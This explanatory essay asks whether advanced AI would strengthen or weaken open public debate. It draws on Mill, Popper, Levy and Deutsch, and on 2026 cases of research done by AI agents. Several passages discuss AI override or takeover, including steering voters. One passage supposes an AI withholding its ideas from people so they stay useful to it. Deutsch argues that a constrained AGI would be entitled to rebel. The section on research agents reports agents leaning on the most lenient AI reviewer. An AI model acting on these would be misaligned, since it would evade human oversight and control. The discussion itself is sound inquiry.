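# Whether advanced AI would strengthen or undermine open critical public debate

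## What open critical debate is, and how advanced AI could change it

Open critical debate is public discussion in which anyone may take part and challenge any claim. Participants keep or drop claims based on the reasons given, regardless of who made them. Scientific journals, newspapers, parliaments, seminars and online forums all host some of this debate, though imperfectly. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds capable people at most intellectual work, including argument, could take part at almost any stage. Some writers expect this to strengthen debate. Others expect machines to overrule human judgement, or people to stop arguing because machines do it for them. Judging between these forecasts requires some idea of what debate is for and why it works when it does.

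### What criticism is for

The classic case for hearing opponents comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*. Mill argued that people can be certain and still be wrong, so an opinion they silence as false may be true. More often, he thought, it is partly true and supplies something the prevailing view leaves out. Even when the opinion is wholly false, people come to hold the true view as a prejudice if they never hear it attacked, and they cannot say why they believe it. In time they also lose its meaning and repeat words that no longer affect what they do.

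Mill argued that people have grounds for acting on a belief only if others are free to contradict it. He was answering the objection that people act on fallible beliefs all the time, and governments levy taxes and fight wars on them, so governments should also be allowed to suppress opinions they believe to be harmful. He replied that relying on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent those attempts.

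Mill also thought a teacher's summary of the other side was too weak, and that people need to hear the arguments from those who believe them and who "do their very utmost for them". Where no real opponent exists, he would have people invent one and give it the best case a devil's advocate could find. Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and will argue almost any side on request. They are poor substitutes for the sincere opponents Mill wanted, but they may be better devil's advocates than any he could have hoped for.

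Karl Popper (1962) argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* that knowledge begins as guesswork and grows through criticism. People propose a conjecture to solve a problem, then try to refute it by argument and severe tests. A refutation teaches them something about the problem, which helps them make a better guess. A conjecture that survives is still a conjecture, because no run of successes makes it certain, or even probable in the mathematical sense. So nobody can settle a question by authority, and if Popper is right, this applies to very intelligent machines as well as to human experts.

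Popper traced open critical debate to the early Greek philosophers, who handed down their stories about the world and invited others to find fault with them. For him, a tradition of criticism consists of the inherited customs and institutions that protect this fault-finding. The customs matter as much as the institutions. Popper recalled a country in south-eastern Europe where the parliamentary opposition was supposed to stop the majority from stealing the taxpayers' money but took a share of it instead. A country could likewise keep every law that protects free speech and still lose the habit of criticism.

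He thought a discussion succeeded if the participants changed their minds to some extent, even if they still disagreed. He also thought they learned more the more their backgrounds differed, provided that each was ready to learn from the other. Later writers use the term "epistemic diversity" for differences in belief, method and assumption among people investigating the same question.

### Why a group can reason better than its members

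Mill wrote that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. He credited human progress to people's ability to correct their errors through discussion and experience. Psychologists have since proposed a mechanism by which people who judge poorly individually might judge well as a group.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence, and to interpret it, in ways that favour what one already believes. In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) argued that this bias, which most psychologists had treated as simply a defect, follows from what reasoning is for. Their argumentative theory of reasoning holds that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to convince others and evaluate the arguments they hear. Speakers who want to convince therefore have no use for evidence against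 their own conclusions, while listeners have every reason to examine what they are told because they could be misled.

When two people hold rival hypotheses, each builds a case for their own and looks for faults in the other's. Together, their biases lead them to scrutinise both hypotheses thoroughly, so neither person needs to be impartial. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) uses this mechanism to argue that AI would have reason to value human disagreement.

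The Wason selection task, a standard puzzle in the psychology of reasoning, gives a small example. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4, but the right answer is A and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule and nothing on the back of the 4 could. About 10 per cent of people get such problems right when working alone, but the figure reached 80 per cent in the group experiments that Mercier and Sperber cite.

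In the transcripts, most participants gave up their first answer only after someone had convinced them it was wrong, which suggests they weren't just copying whoever seemed cleverest. General intelligence also only weakly predicts who will solve the task, with a correlation of 0.33. Extra motivation doesn't explain the gain either, since paying people for right answers mostly fails to improve their reasoning. On some problems, no member of the group starts with the whole answer, but several are partly right and the group keeps the correct parts.

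The gains are clearest on problems with a provably right answer, where one person who sees it can show the rest. Mercier and Sperber report very mixed results on other group tasks, and most political and moral disputes are closer to those. The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate what public debate achieves. Experiments on groups of people are also only indirect evidence about groups that include a machine.

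The evolutionary part of the theory is also open to challenge. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, granted that reasoning may have evolved for argument but held that it later came to support reflective thinking and important decisions. The group results hold either way, but his point matters for AI because a system with a different history and different limits might do by itself the kind of reasoning that people do best in groups.

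### When debate fails

The mechanism works only when people really disagree. When everyone in a group already shares a view, each member adds arguments for it, nobody examines them, and the group becomes more certain. Mercier and Sperber regard this as a product of artificial settings, such as committees whose members must discuss something they already agree on. That seems too optimistic about the internet, where people who agree seek each other out and talk for hours.

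Open critical debate also requires that every side be heard, not just allowed to speak. Mill wrote that truth has a chance only to the extent that each opinion with some truth in it finds advocates who can make others listen. People have unequal money, skill and access to an audience, and free speech alone does not correct this. In *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, Manin argues that even free speech and a diverse set of participants do not guarantee that opposing arguments will be debated against each other. He proposes that someone organise these debates and keep them separate from electoral competition.

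People can also argue in bad faith. Mill thought the worst offences in argument were sophistry, suppressing facts and misstating an opponent's view, but that people commit them sincerely so often that the law could never tell the dishonest from the mistaken. Abuse does the most harm when it is aimed at people with unpopular views, because it frightens them into silence and discourages others from listening to them. Listeners protect themselves by adjusting their trust to a speaker's competence and goodwill, and by checking new claims against what they already believe. Both defences may work less well against an AI system that can draw on far more knowledge than the listener and was built by people the listener has never met.

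Even a debate that works may not make its participants wiser. Mill conceded that free discussion often hardens partisans, who reject a truth more fiercely because an opponent said it, but he thought it benefits calmer bystanders who hear both sides. A test of whether AI improves debate should therefore look at audiences as well as the people arguing.

### Four roles for AI

Arguments about AI and debate often go wrong because one writer has a search tool in mind and another a rival mind.

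As a source of information, an AI system answers questions, looks things up and summarises. The risk is that if millions of people ask the same few systems, they will all miss whatever the answers leave out, with no one else in the conversation to object.

An AI advocate argues for a conclusion that somebody has chosen. It could give a minority view the capable defender it lacks, as Mill wanted, but it could just as easily amplify the views of whoever can pay for the most copies.

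An AI mediator sorts people's contributions, restates one side's view to the other, or drafts a text that both might accept. It might arrange the confrontations that Manin asks for, but it might also remove the disagreement before anyone has learned from it.

The independent participant is different because it enters the debate with aims of its own. People disagree about whether to build one at all. In Walker's podcast conversation *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the physicist David Deutsch argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human thinking, would be a person with rights, and that society should bring it up within what Popper called traditions of criticism. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that people would do better to build AI systems as tools.

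One system can fill several of these roles in a single conversation. A user who asks a chatbot for a neutral summary of a dispute may get advocacy instead, though neither the user nor the company intended it.

Language models already serve as sources, advocates and mediators. By late 2026 they converse on almost any subject, write working software and, as agents, carry out long tasks with little supervision. People consult them at work, in study and at home. As recently as 2016, Levy could still write that machines solved only specific problems and lacked the flexibility to follow a conversation from topic to topic. People disagree about whether any system is AGI yet, especially in Deutsch's stricter sense, which requires the ability to create new explanations. Because capabilities have risen quickly, experiments on models from 2024 or 2025 may understate how well today's systems inform or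 persuade. Such experiments are even weaker evidence about systems that could out-argue everyone.

### Absorption, override and displacement

Three outcomes recur in the literature. In absorption, AI takes part in human intellectual culture and strengthens its critical debate. Machines and people both offer conjectures and objections, which exposes each side's mistakes sooner. In override, AI systems settle matters by superior power or influence, whatever people conclude in debate. Human extinction would be the extreme case, but a system that could steer any electorate at will would also count. In displacement, people gradually stop producing, selecting and contesting ideas because machines do it for them. Levy describes one version, in which well-meaning machines keep people as "pampered pets" whose thinking no longer matters.

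Displacement is easy to confuse with override, in which people may go on objecting but their objections change nothing. In displacement, objections would still count, but nobody makes them. This can happen without any conflict, and each step may look sensible to the person who takes it.

Displacement might even come with more accurate answers. Mill considered a similar arrangement, in which ordinary people do not follow the arguments themselves but trust that some expert can answer every objection. He replied that somebody must still raise the objections, and that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory unless the objector is free to say it is not. A society could therefore hold more true beliefs but be worse at finding out which of its beliefs are false.

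Absorption, displacement and override can occur together. Imagine a future country where people and machines in mathematics departments trade conjectures and find holes in each other's proofs. Its planning offices approve whatever a model recommends because nobody on the staff can follow the reasons any more. At election time, one powerful system sends each undecided voter the message most likely to sway them, and what the candidates say in public hardly affects the result. These outcomes can also reinforce each other, since people who have lost the habit of argument are badly placed to resist a system that tries to overrule them.

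The likelihood of override depends partly on the goals a very capable system would have. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Levy associates the thesis with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warns about superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which goals an actual system would have. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a system will care about human reasons or human welfare. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker similarly argued that a system's goals are separate from its computational abilities. Deutsch disagreed, arguing that a creative system must choose between conflicting goals, which requires values it can change.

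### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- Would a highly capable AI learn anything from human disagreement that it could not generate for itself?
- Does the ability to create new knowledge bring with it the ability to criticise and revise one's own goals?
- When an AI argues a case, do people move towards the truth, or towards whichever side the AI is on?
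- Can people tell which of two opposing AIs is right about something they cannot check themselves?
- Do AI mediators improve deliberation, or only produce agreement?
- Does wide use of a few similar systems narrow the range of ideas that people hold?
- Do people who rely on AI keep the habit of critical thinking?
- Can public forums stay open to everyone and independent of the companies that run the systems, with people still doing the talking?

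## The argument that AI would need human culture and human disagreement

Levy argued that real human critics would probably remain worth having, even for a highly capable AI. Such an AI would have little use for them if it could produce every worthwhile objection itself. If Levy's argument works, even an AI with no concern for human welfare would have a reason to keep people alive and thinking.

He was answering two fears about the singularity, the point at which machines design ever more intelligent machines and far surpass people. The fears were that such machines would wipe out humanity or keep people as pampered pets.

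### Why intelligence alone does not explain human success

Levy begins by rejecting a popular explanation of how people came to live almost everywhere on Earth. The explanation, which he finds in Steven Pinker's work, is that humans have general intelligence and can reason their way through the problems of a new environment. Levy calls this the Martian model, after the novel and film in which a stranded astronaut survives through scientific ingenuity. His main evidence against it is what happened to explorers.

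In 1846 two British ships under Sir John Franklin got stuck in sea ice at King William Island in the Arctic. The crews were well equipped and Franklin was on his fourth Arctic trip, but every man died. The Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources. About fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters there because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed.

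Those skills were elaborate. The Inuit of the region scraped and stretched caribou skins and sewed them into parkas that kept heat in but let moisture out. They wore three layers of stockings, each of a different design, under two kinds of boots. Their snow houses stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, while the walls stayed cold enough not to melt. These skills were a product of cumulative culture, in which generations of people make small improvements and copy them from one another until the result is more than anyone could have invented alone.

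The Burke and Wills expedition across Australia ended in disaster in 1861, partly because the explorers left out a step in preparing their food. Local Aboriginal people gave them cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers looked down on their hosts, refused further help and ground the seeds themselves as they had seen others do, not knowing that the seed cases had to be roasted first. The food filled them up but depleted their vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

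Levy also cites an experiment in which adults used a rake with its tines down to pull in out-of-reach sweets, which works badly because the sweets slip through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, while children tended to copy the adults. He takes this as a sign that copying local methods has usually served humans better than working things out. Even experts often can't explain why their techniques work.

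These cases show that clever people can't quickly invent what a culture took centuries to build. They are weaker evidence about machines. Franklin's men had little time and could not risk many failed experiments, whereas a machine may be able to try millions of variations and lose little when one fails. *Machine Culture*, a review by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues of how AI affects cultural change, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any record of human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered human strategies and then found better ones.

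Levy can partly accommodate this. He accepts that culture helps most in environments that change, though not too fast, and that a machine might do without new culture if its environment never changed. The rules of Go never change and every game has a clear result, so a program can find out for itself what works. Parts of mathematics and programming resemble Go because a computer can check the answers, but most questions that people argue about in public are not like this.

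### What a machine would gain from culture

Levy argues that any thinker needs some shortcuts, because almost anything can turn out to be relevant to anything else. Even choosing a restaurant could involve the price, the weather, the distance and where one is going afterwards, so a faster processor would still need a rule for when to stop considering more factors. This is a reply to the objection that people may need culture only because they think poorly by themselves. According to the objection, people are slow, rely on rules of thumb and favour their own hypotheses, and engineers could leave those defects out of a machine.

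He adds that some reasoning defects are useful in groups, as confirmation bias is when people with rival theories argue. Engineers who removed this bias from an AI might make it better at reasoning alone but worse at reasoning with others.

Levy accepts that machines could develop a culture of their own by building on one another's discoveries. They might even improve the process, for example by testing many variants of an idea in simulation before adopting one. This could produce an acceleration that he calls a cultural ratchet. At this point the argument seems to favor machines over people, since machines would have culture as well as greater intelligence.

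He answers that collective reasoning works better when the participants hold different opinions and assumptions. Machines could try to simulate other points of view, but he suspects that drawing on existing diversity may be more efficient. The machines would therefore have reason to let people go on living, in conditions good enough for people to explore questions that interest the machines.

Levy cites evidence that even ignorant dissent helps a group, but he thinks human culture would be more useful to AIs if it did not fall too far behind them. He expects AIs' innovations to spread to people, as innovations have often spread between hostile human groups.

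Go again provides some evidence. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players copied some of its moves, but they also began to make moves unlike those of AlphaGo or earlier players. The researchers measured quality with a variant of AlphaGo Zero, so the scores may partly reward playing like a machine, but that doesn't explain the new kinds of move. AlphaGo Zero, however, didn't need human moves, which suggests that people can learn from AI even when it no longer learns from them.

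### Where Levy thinks he could be wrong

Levy does not claim that his argument is decisive. He concedes that a superintelligence might solve problems so well that it needed no culture at all. Machines might also outpace humans by using the cultural ratchet in ways that did people more harm than good. Or they might simulate diversity better than they could gather it from real people. He says it would take detailed modelling to judge how likely these outcomes are.

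He also considers a machine that has read everything people have written, from journals to novels, and is more intelligent than they are. It might still lack the practical skills that nobody can fully write down, though he notes that a machine with a suitable body could acquire those too. He argues that because the world keeps changing, such a machine would still want whatever human culture produces next, and so would need people to flourish. That holds only if people keep producing work worth reading. If machines make most of the new discoveries, they could get most of what they need from one another.

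The concession about simulated diversity has become more serious since 2016, because language models can now argue from many viewpoints on request. There is some evidence that they still need people. Brinkmann and colleagues discuss model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on machine-made text produce an ever narrower range of output as common patterns crowd out rare ones. Fresh human material may prevent this, but Brinkmann and colleagues think machines could probably find ways to preserve variety without human help. Human groups already preserve variety when people conform to their neighbours, because different places then keep different customs.

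Levy's conclusion therefore depends on how much a weaker thinker improves a stronger one's answers and whether another machine could do the same job with fewer resources, neither of which he estimates.

### How much a weaker thinker adds

The following example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. An AI and a person each estimate next year's wheat harvest. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, so their average squared error, the error variance, measures how good they are. Call the AI's error variance *a* and the person's *h*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The AI takes a weighted average of the two estimates. The best weight to put on the person's estimate is

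*w* = (*a* − *ρ*√(*ah*)) / (*a* + *h* − 2*ρ*√(*ah*))

and the error variance of the combined estimate is then

*V* = *ah*(1 − *ρ*²) / (*a* + *h* − 2*ρ*√(*ah*)).

With the AI's error variance set at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Person's error variance | Correlation of errors | Weight on the person | Combined error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
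| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

A person whose typical error is twice the AI's can still improve a combined estimate substantially. If their errors are independent of the AI's, the person's estimate gets a fifth of the weight and cuts the error variance by 20 per cent compared with the AI alone. If the errors are still independent but the person's error variance is 100 times the AI's, the gain falls to about 1 per cent. If the person's typical error is twice the AI's but the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person adds nothing.

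The person's estimate adds nothing when *ρ* equals √(*a*/*h*), the AI's typical error divided by the person's. If the AI's variance is 1, that point is 0.5 for a person with variance 4 and 0.1 for a person with variance 100. So the more accurate an AI is relative to people, the more independent of it they must be for their estimates to help.

Adding people helps only if they differ from one another. If a hundred people each had an error variance of 100 and their errors were independent, their average would be as accurate as the AI, and combining the two would halve the error variance. If the people's errors had a correlation of 0.1, the error variance of their average could never fall below 10, and adding their average to the AI's estimate would reduce the AI's error variance by at most about 9 per cent, however many people joined.

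A second AI may help as much as the person does. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + *r*)/2. At a correlation of 0.6, the second AI is worth as much as the independent person with variance 4. Even at a correlation of 0.98, it matches the person with variance 100. Developers who could train AIs to make moderately different mistakes would therefore remove much of the reason for consulting people. An independent person would still improve the pair's estimate, but by less than they would improve a single AI's.

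These calculations leave out argument, the part of debate Levy cares about most. An argument can show the listener a mistake, which an estimate can't do because it only shifts an average. For example, someone whose harvest forecasts are usually very poor may notice that the data omit a whole province. The AI can check this and correct the error completely, however bad the person's other forecasts were. A critic's value in such cases depends on their best objection and on how hard it is to sort good objections from bad. Critics can also ask a better question, and moral questions may have no agreed figure to estimate.

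All this makes human critics look more valuable than they do in the table, but machines can also produce objections, and very quickly. Levy's case would be stronger with evidence that people raise good objections that machines would miss.

### Whether useful people would be free people

Even if people turn out to be useful critics, an AI would not necessarily have reason to treat them well. Levy says it would want people to flourish enough to explore questions it cares about, but a few thousand researchers in a comfortable institute might satisfy that condition. The AI would have no such reason to protect people with nothing to contribute to those questions. Its reason to support human critics could also be too weak to affect its decisions, since it would hardly give up much land or energy for a 1 per cent gain in accuracy if it had other uses for those resources.

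An AI that needed honest objections would have to make it safe for people to disagree with it, because frightened people tell a powerful listener what they think it wants to hear. This would give people some freedom, but the AI could limit this freedom to the subjects it cared about. Governments have allowed physicists to argue freely about physics while banning opposition parties, and an AI might similarly welcome criticism of its theorems from people who had no power to switch it off.

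The link to human welfare is weaker still. Hungry, frightened people do poor research, which gives the AI some reason to feed and reassure them. But isolation, hardship and conflict often lead people to see the world differently, so an AI that valued only the variety might leave those conditions in place. It might even find people useful without listening to them, by using their estimates to correct errors it shares with them. For a person with variance 4 whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the AI's, the best weight on their estimate would be minus one third. The AI would improve its answer by moving it away from theirs, and would gain as much as it could from a person with the same variance and independent errors.

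Levy hopes both that people will keep up with AI and that they will stay different from it, but these hopes are in tension. The last row of the table shows what could happen if people learned from the AI. Their error variance falls from 4 to 2, but they pick up some of the AI's mistakes, so the correlation between their errors and the AI's rises from 0 to 0.5. Although they are better informed, the combined variance rises from 0.80 to 0.95, so they are less useful to the AI. A system that valued people only for their independence would have reason to keep its best ideas from them.

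I think people's usefulness to an AI would at most give it a reason to keep some of them thinking. Respect for people in general would need another basis, such as values the AI already held or institutions strong enough to constrain it.

### Models as a form of human culture

Levy imagined a machine that starts outside human culture and might choose to draw on it. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that today's large models are already part of that culture. They group the models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know.

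A language model condenses a large body of human text into a statistical summary, much as a market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number and loses most of the detail. The model's summary also loses detail, but the model can rearrange it into new text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

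If models are like libraries, they need authors. Farrell and colleagues argue that imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated, and that innovation comes from people, who can form new beliefs and test them against the world. They think a conflict of interest between those who produce information and those who distribute it threatens the supply of new work. The owners of a few large models can profit from cheap access to other people's work, while the people who produce it want to be paid. They also suggest letting models with different perspectives debate one another, which might provide some of the variety that Levy expected from people.

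The economist Glen Weyl makes a similar argument in a talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He says that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent because they can do things no individual can. If engineers separated AI from people, he argues, it would be dangerous because it would lack the feedback that keeps such systems stable, and less useful because it would have no place in the work people do. This gives engineers a reason to keep AI connected to people, but it doesn't show that a very capable system would maintain the connection on its own.

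Brinkmann and colleagues give machines a larger role in culture. They call culture that machines transmit or generate "machine culture", and they describe cultural change as variation, transmission and selection. Recommendation systems already select much of what people see, and chatbots pass on knowledge as teachers do. Machines also add variants. Language models mostly recombine human ideas, but systems that learn by trial and error, like AlphaGo Zero, can find solutions foreign to any human tradition.

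Brinkmann and colleagues' example from science is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. It outdid generations of scientists and tens of thousands of volunteers who had worked on the problem. They suggest that scientists might respond by collecting more data for such programs and spending less time refining theories. AI would then still depend on human inquiry, but more for measurements than for arguments, which would be a form of displacement.

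The comparison with libraries still describes well where large models' knowledge came from, but since early 2025 it has become a weaker description of what they can do with it. Farrell and colleagues contrasted these models with intelligent agents, which act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence arrives, and set themselves new goals. They allowed that artificial agents might exist one day but denied that making models bigger would produce them. By 2026 companies were running language models as agents that used tools and worked for days. These agents write programs, run experiments and drop hypotheses that fail, so they do at least some of what Farrell and colleagues attributed only to intelligent agents, although people still give them their goals.

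### The dispute over an enzyme discovery

Two cases from 2026 show how much research by such agents still depends on people. One began with Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which reported that the AI company's model Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Researchers first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists now use to edit genes, as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

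Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* how the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed that the DNA beside one enzyme's gene contained a series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

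Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group had not published its findings but had shared key parts of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own* (2026). Mestre asked whether Claude had reasoned its way to the result or had been guided by his work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists could not see them.

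NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool* notes that no public evidence shows Anthropic used Mestre's work. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude spotting the repeats while it examined the DNA directly. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence supports Anthropic's account of how the agent found the pattern, but all of it comes from the company itself.

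Even on that account, people supplied most of the materials. Scientists had gathered and sequenced the DNA, and earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. Anthropic's staff chose the enzyme family and ran the laboratory tests. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the first check on whether the repeats produce RNA used data other scientists had published in 2022. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

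In this case, the agents took data, prior results and a direction from people. They did not need human disagreement to find the pattern, which is a problem for Levy's argument. Disagreement was useful afterwards, when Mestre challenged the claim of novelty with knowledge that he says only his group and its chatbot had, and outside biologists pointed out that the results did not demonstrate gene editing. People who work on a problem know things that no public database contains, and this may be a more lasting reason to consult them than their different ways of thinking.

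That knowledge reaches an AI only if people are willing to share it. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models. If many researchers fear that an AI company will beat them to their own discoveries, they may keep their ideas away from AI altogether. Farrell and colleagues described this conflict between producers and distributors.

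### When researchers marked the agents' work

The enzyme search had a clear goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle questions where part of the work is deciding what counts as an answer. They took the questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when new tabular data differ from the data a model was built to handle. The findings were not yet online, so the agents could not look them up.

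Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, rented processors, web access and $3,000 to spend on the model. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. Both reviewers rejected the papers they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents managed the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their opening hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. They went wrong when those hypotheses ran into problems. The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and settled for narrow negative findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such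 signal could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to outside AI reviewing tools. These reviewers raised many of the faults the human experts found most damning, including the hand-picked examples. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and scaling back their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. The AI reviewers had also buried the fatal faults among minor ones.

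This result is mixed evidence for Levy's argument. Machines produced most of the objections that experts would have made, which suggests that simulated critics can do part of the job he assigned to people. But the objections did little good, because the agents could not tell which ones mattered or think of a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether a human critic joining partway through would have rescued the work. They also cannot say whether the AI reviewers recognise good research, since both papers were bad and the reviewers might reject everything.

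Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. Blind reviewers were more favorable in a different case in 2025, when one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 passed the bar for a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues give such acceptances little weight, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes.

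Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in most of the same ways on the tabular-data task, though it did find and use real data that had changed over time or between settings. In trial runs, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers without extended reasoning than with it, which suggests that better models would do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer systems.

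## The argument that thinking machines would join an open society

Levy thought an AI might spare people because their disagreement was useful to it. David Deutsch instead argues that a machine able to create explanations would be a person, and that persons who grow up as full members of an open society mostly support it. He warns that people might enslave such machines and provoke a revolt. If he is right, whether AGI leads to absorption or override depends largely on how people treat it.

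### From imitation to personhood

*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) begins with how people learn from one another. Someone watching a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling for it has to guess what each step is for. Most first guesses are wrong, so the learner must also find and correct mistakes. Deutsch therefore sees copying anything complicated as a way of working things out, whereas Levy treated copying as an alternative to it.

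He argues that Bayesian updating, which shifts confidence among hypotheses as evidence arrives, can't explain this ability because it never supplies a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Like Popper, he holds that new knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism, and he concludes that any brain or computer that thinks must do so in basically this way. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations.

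A chess engine's goal never changes, and according to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's design of 1948 has come from further narrowing the program's search to moves likely to reach that goal. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but halfway through a game it might decide to play the most interesting move instead, invent a new game, or refuse to play, all options that the engine's designers left out.

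Deutsch argues that the search for understanding has no objective fixed in advance, because objectives are ideas and thinkers revise them as they go. Nobody could therefore write a testable specification for an AGI, or prove from its starting state what it would never think. He concludes that the usual method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped" by anyone who wants to build an AGI.

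Making an AGI would be more like raising a child than writing other software. Deutsch thinks building one that could not help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child to be unable to choose a path in life, and that the victim would be entitled to rebel. He also opposes trying to evolve an AGI from simpler programs in a simulated world, since nobody knows how to do this without causing vast suffering. He thinks none of this applies to present systems, so giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, may be weird but does it no harm.

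His remedy is to give AGIs full human rights and "the same cultural membership as humans". He accepts that some would become criminals. Courts could fine them, since an AGI needs hardware and so has something to lose, but he doubts that fear of punishment is the main reason anyone keeps promises. In Walker's dialogue he guessed that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. He thought people could do better with AGIs if they adapted their laws, including education laws, in time.

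### What prehistory tells us about constrained minds

Early humans and their ancestors made clothes and campfires, then went hundreds of thousands of years with almost no improvement, which is puzzling if creative minds are so powerful. Deutsch argues that creativity evolved because it helped people take in their culture, and that societies then used it to suppress novelty. Ideas passed on unchanged outlasted ideas that people altered, so societies trained children to dread anything new. Adults in such societies aimed only to collect rewards and avoid punishments, which is why he thinks rewards and punishments are the wrong basis for an AGI.

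He finds this history somewhat reassuring. He argues that the more tightly someone forces a mind into a single obsession, the worse it becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. A machine bent on turning the planet into paper clips, a standard example of a harmful goal that he associates with Bostrom, would get stuck as those societies did.

The same history also supports a more worrying conclusion, that a single-minded machine could fall well short of its creative potential and still easily overpower people. The thinking of these conformist humans was stunted by human standards, yet Deutsch says they outclassed every other large animal and quickly became the top predator.

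Deutsch's explanation of the long standstill also has rivals. One is that small populations have fewer people to invent things and pass them on. He grants that population matters but points out that ancient Athens outdid the rest of the world with few people. Athens, however, had inherited its alphabet and much else from a far larger network of peoples.

### Whether people could follow an AGI's reasoning

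A debate between people and AGIs would be worth having only if each side could understand the other. Deutsch thinks they could, because of what he calls universality. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the brain is such a computer, so speed and memory, which technology can increase, are the only limits that hardware places on human thought.

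Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* also argues that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. An AGI could know more than people at a given moment, but it couldn't be beyond their understanding in the way that people are beyond the understanding of ants.

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some concepts may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied, in his conversation with Patel, that if understanding such a concept required a special part of the brain, that part would itself be a computer exchanging signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could therefore do the same job, he argued. He applied this even to love, saying that someone born without the necessary part of the brain could acquire the capacity from an implant.

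If Deutsch is right, a sceptical person could always ask an AGI for its reasons, study them and look for mistakes. But if Rees is right, people would have to take some of its conclusions on trust and could no longer take part in criticism on those questions.

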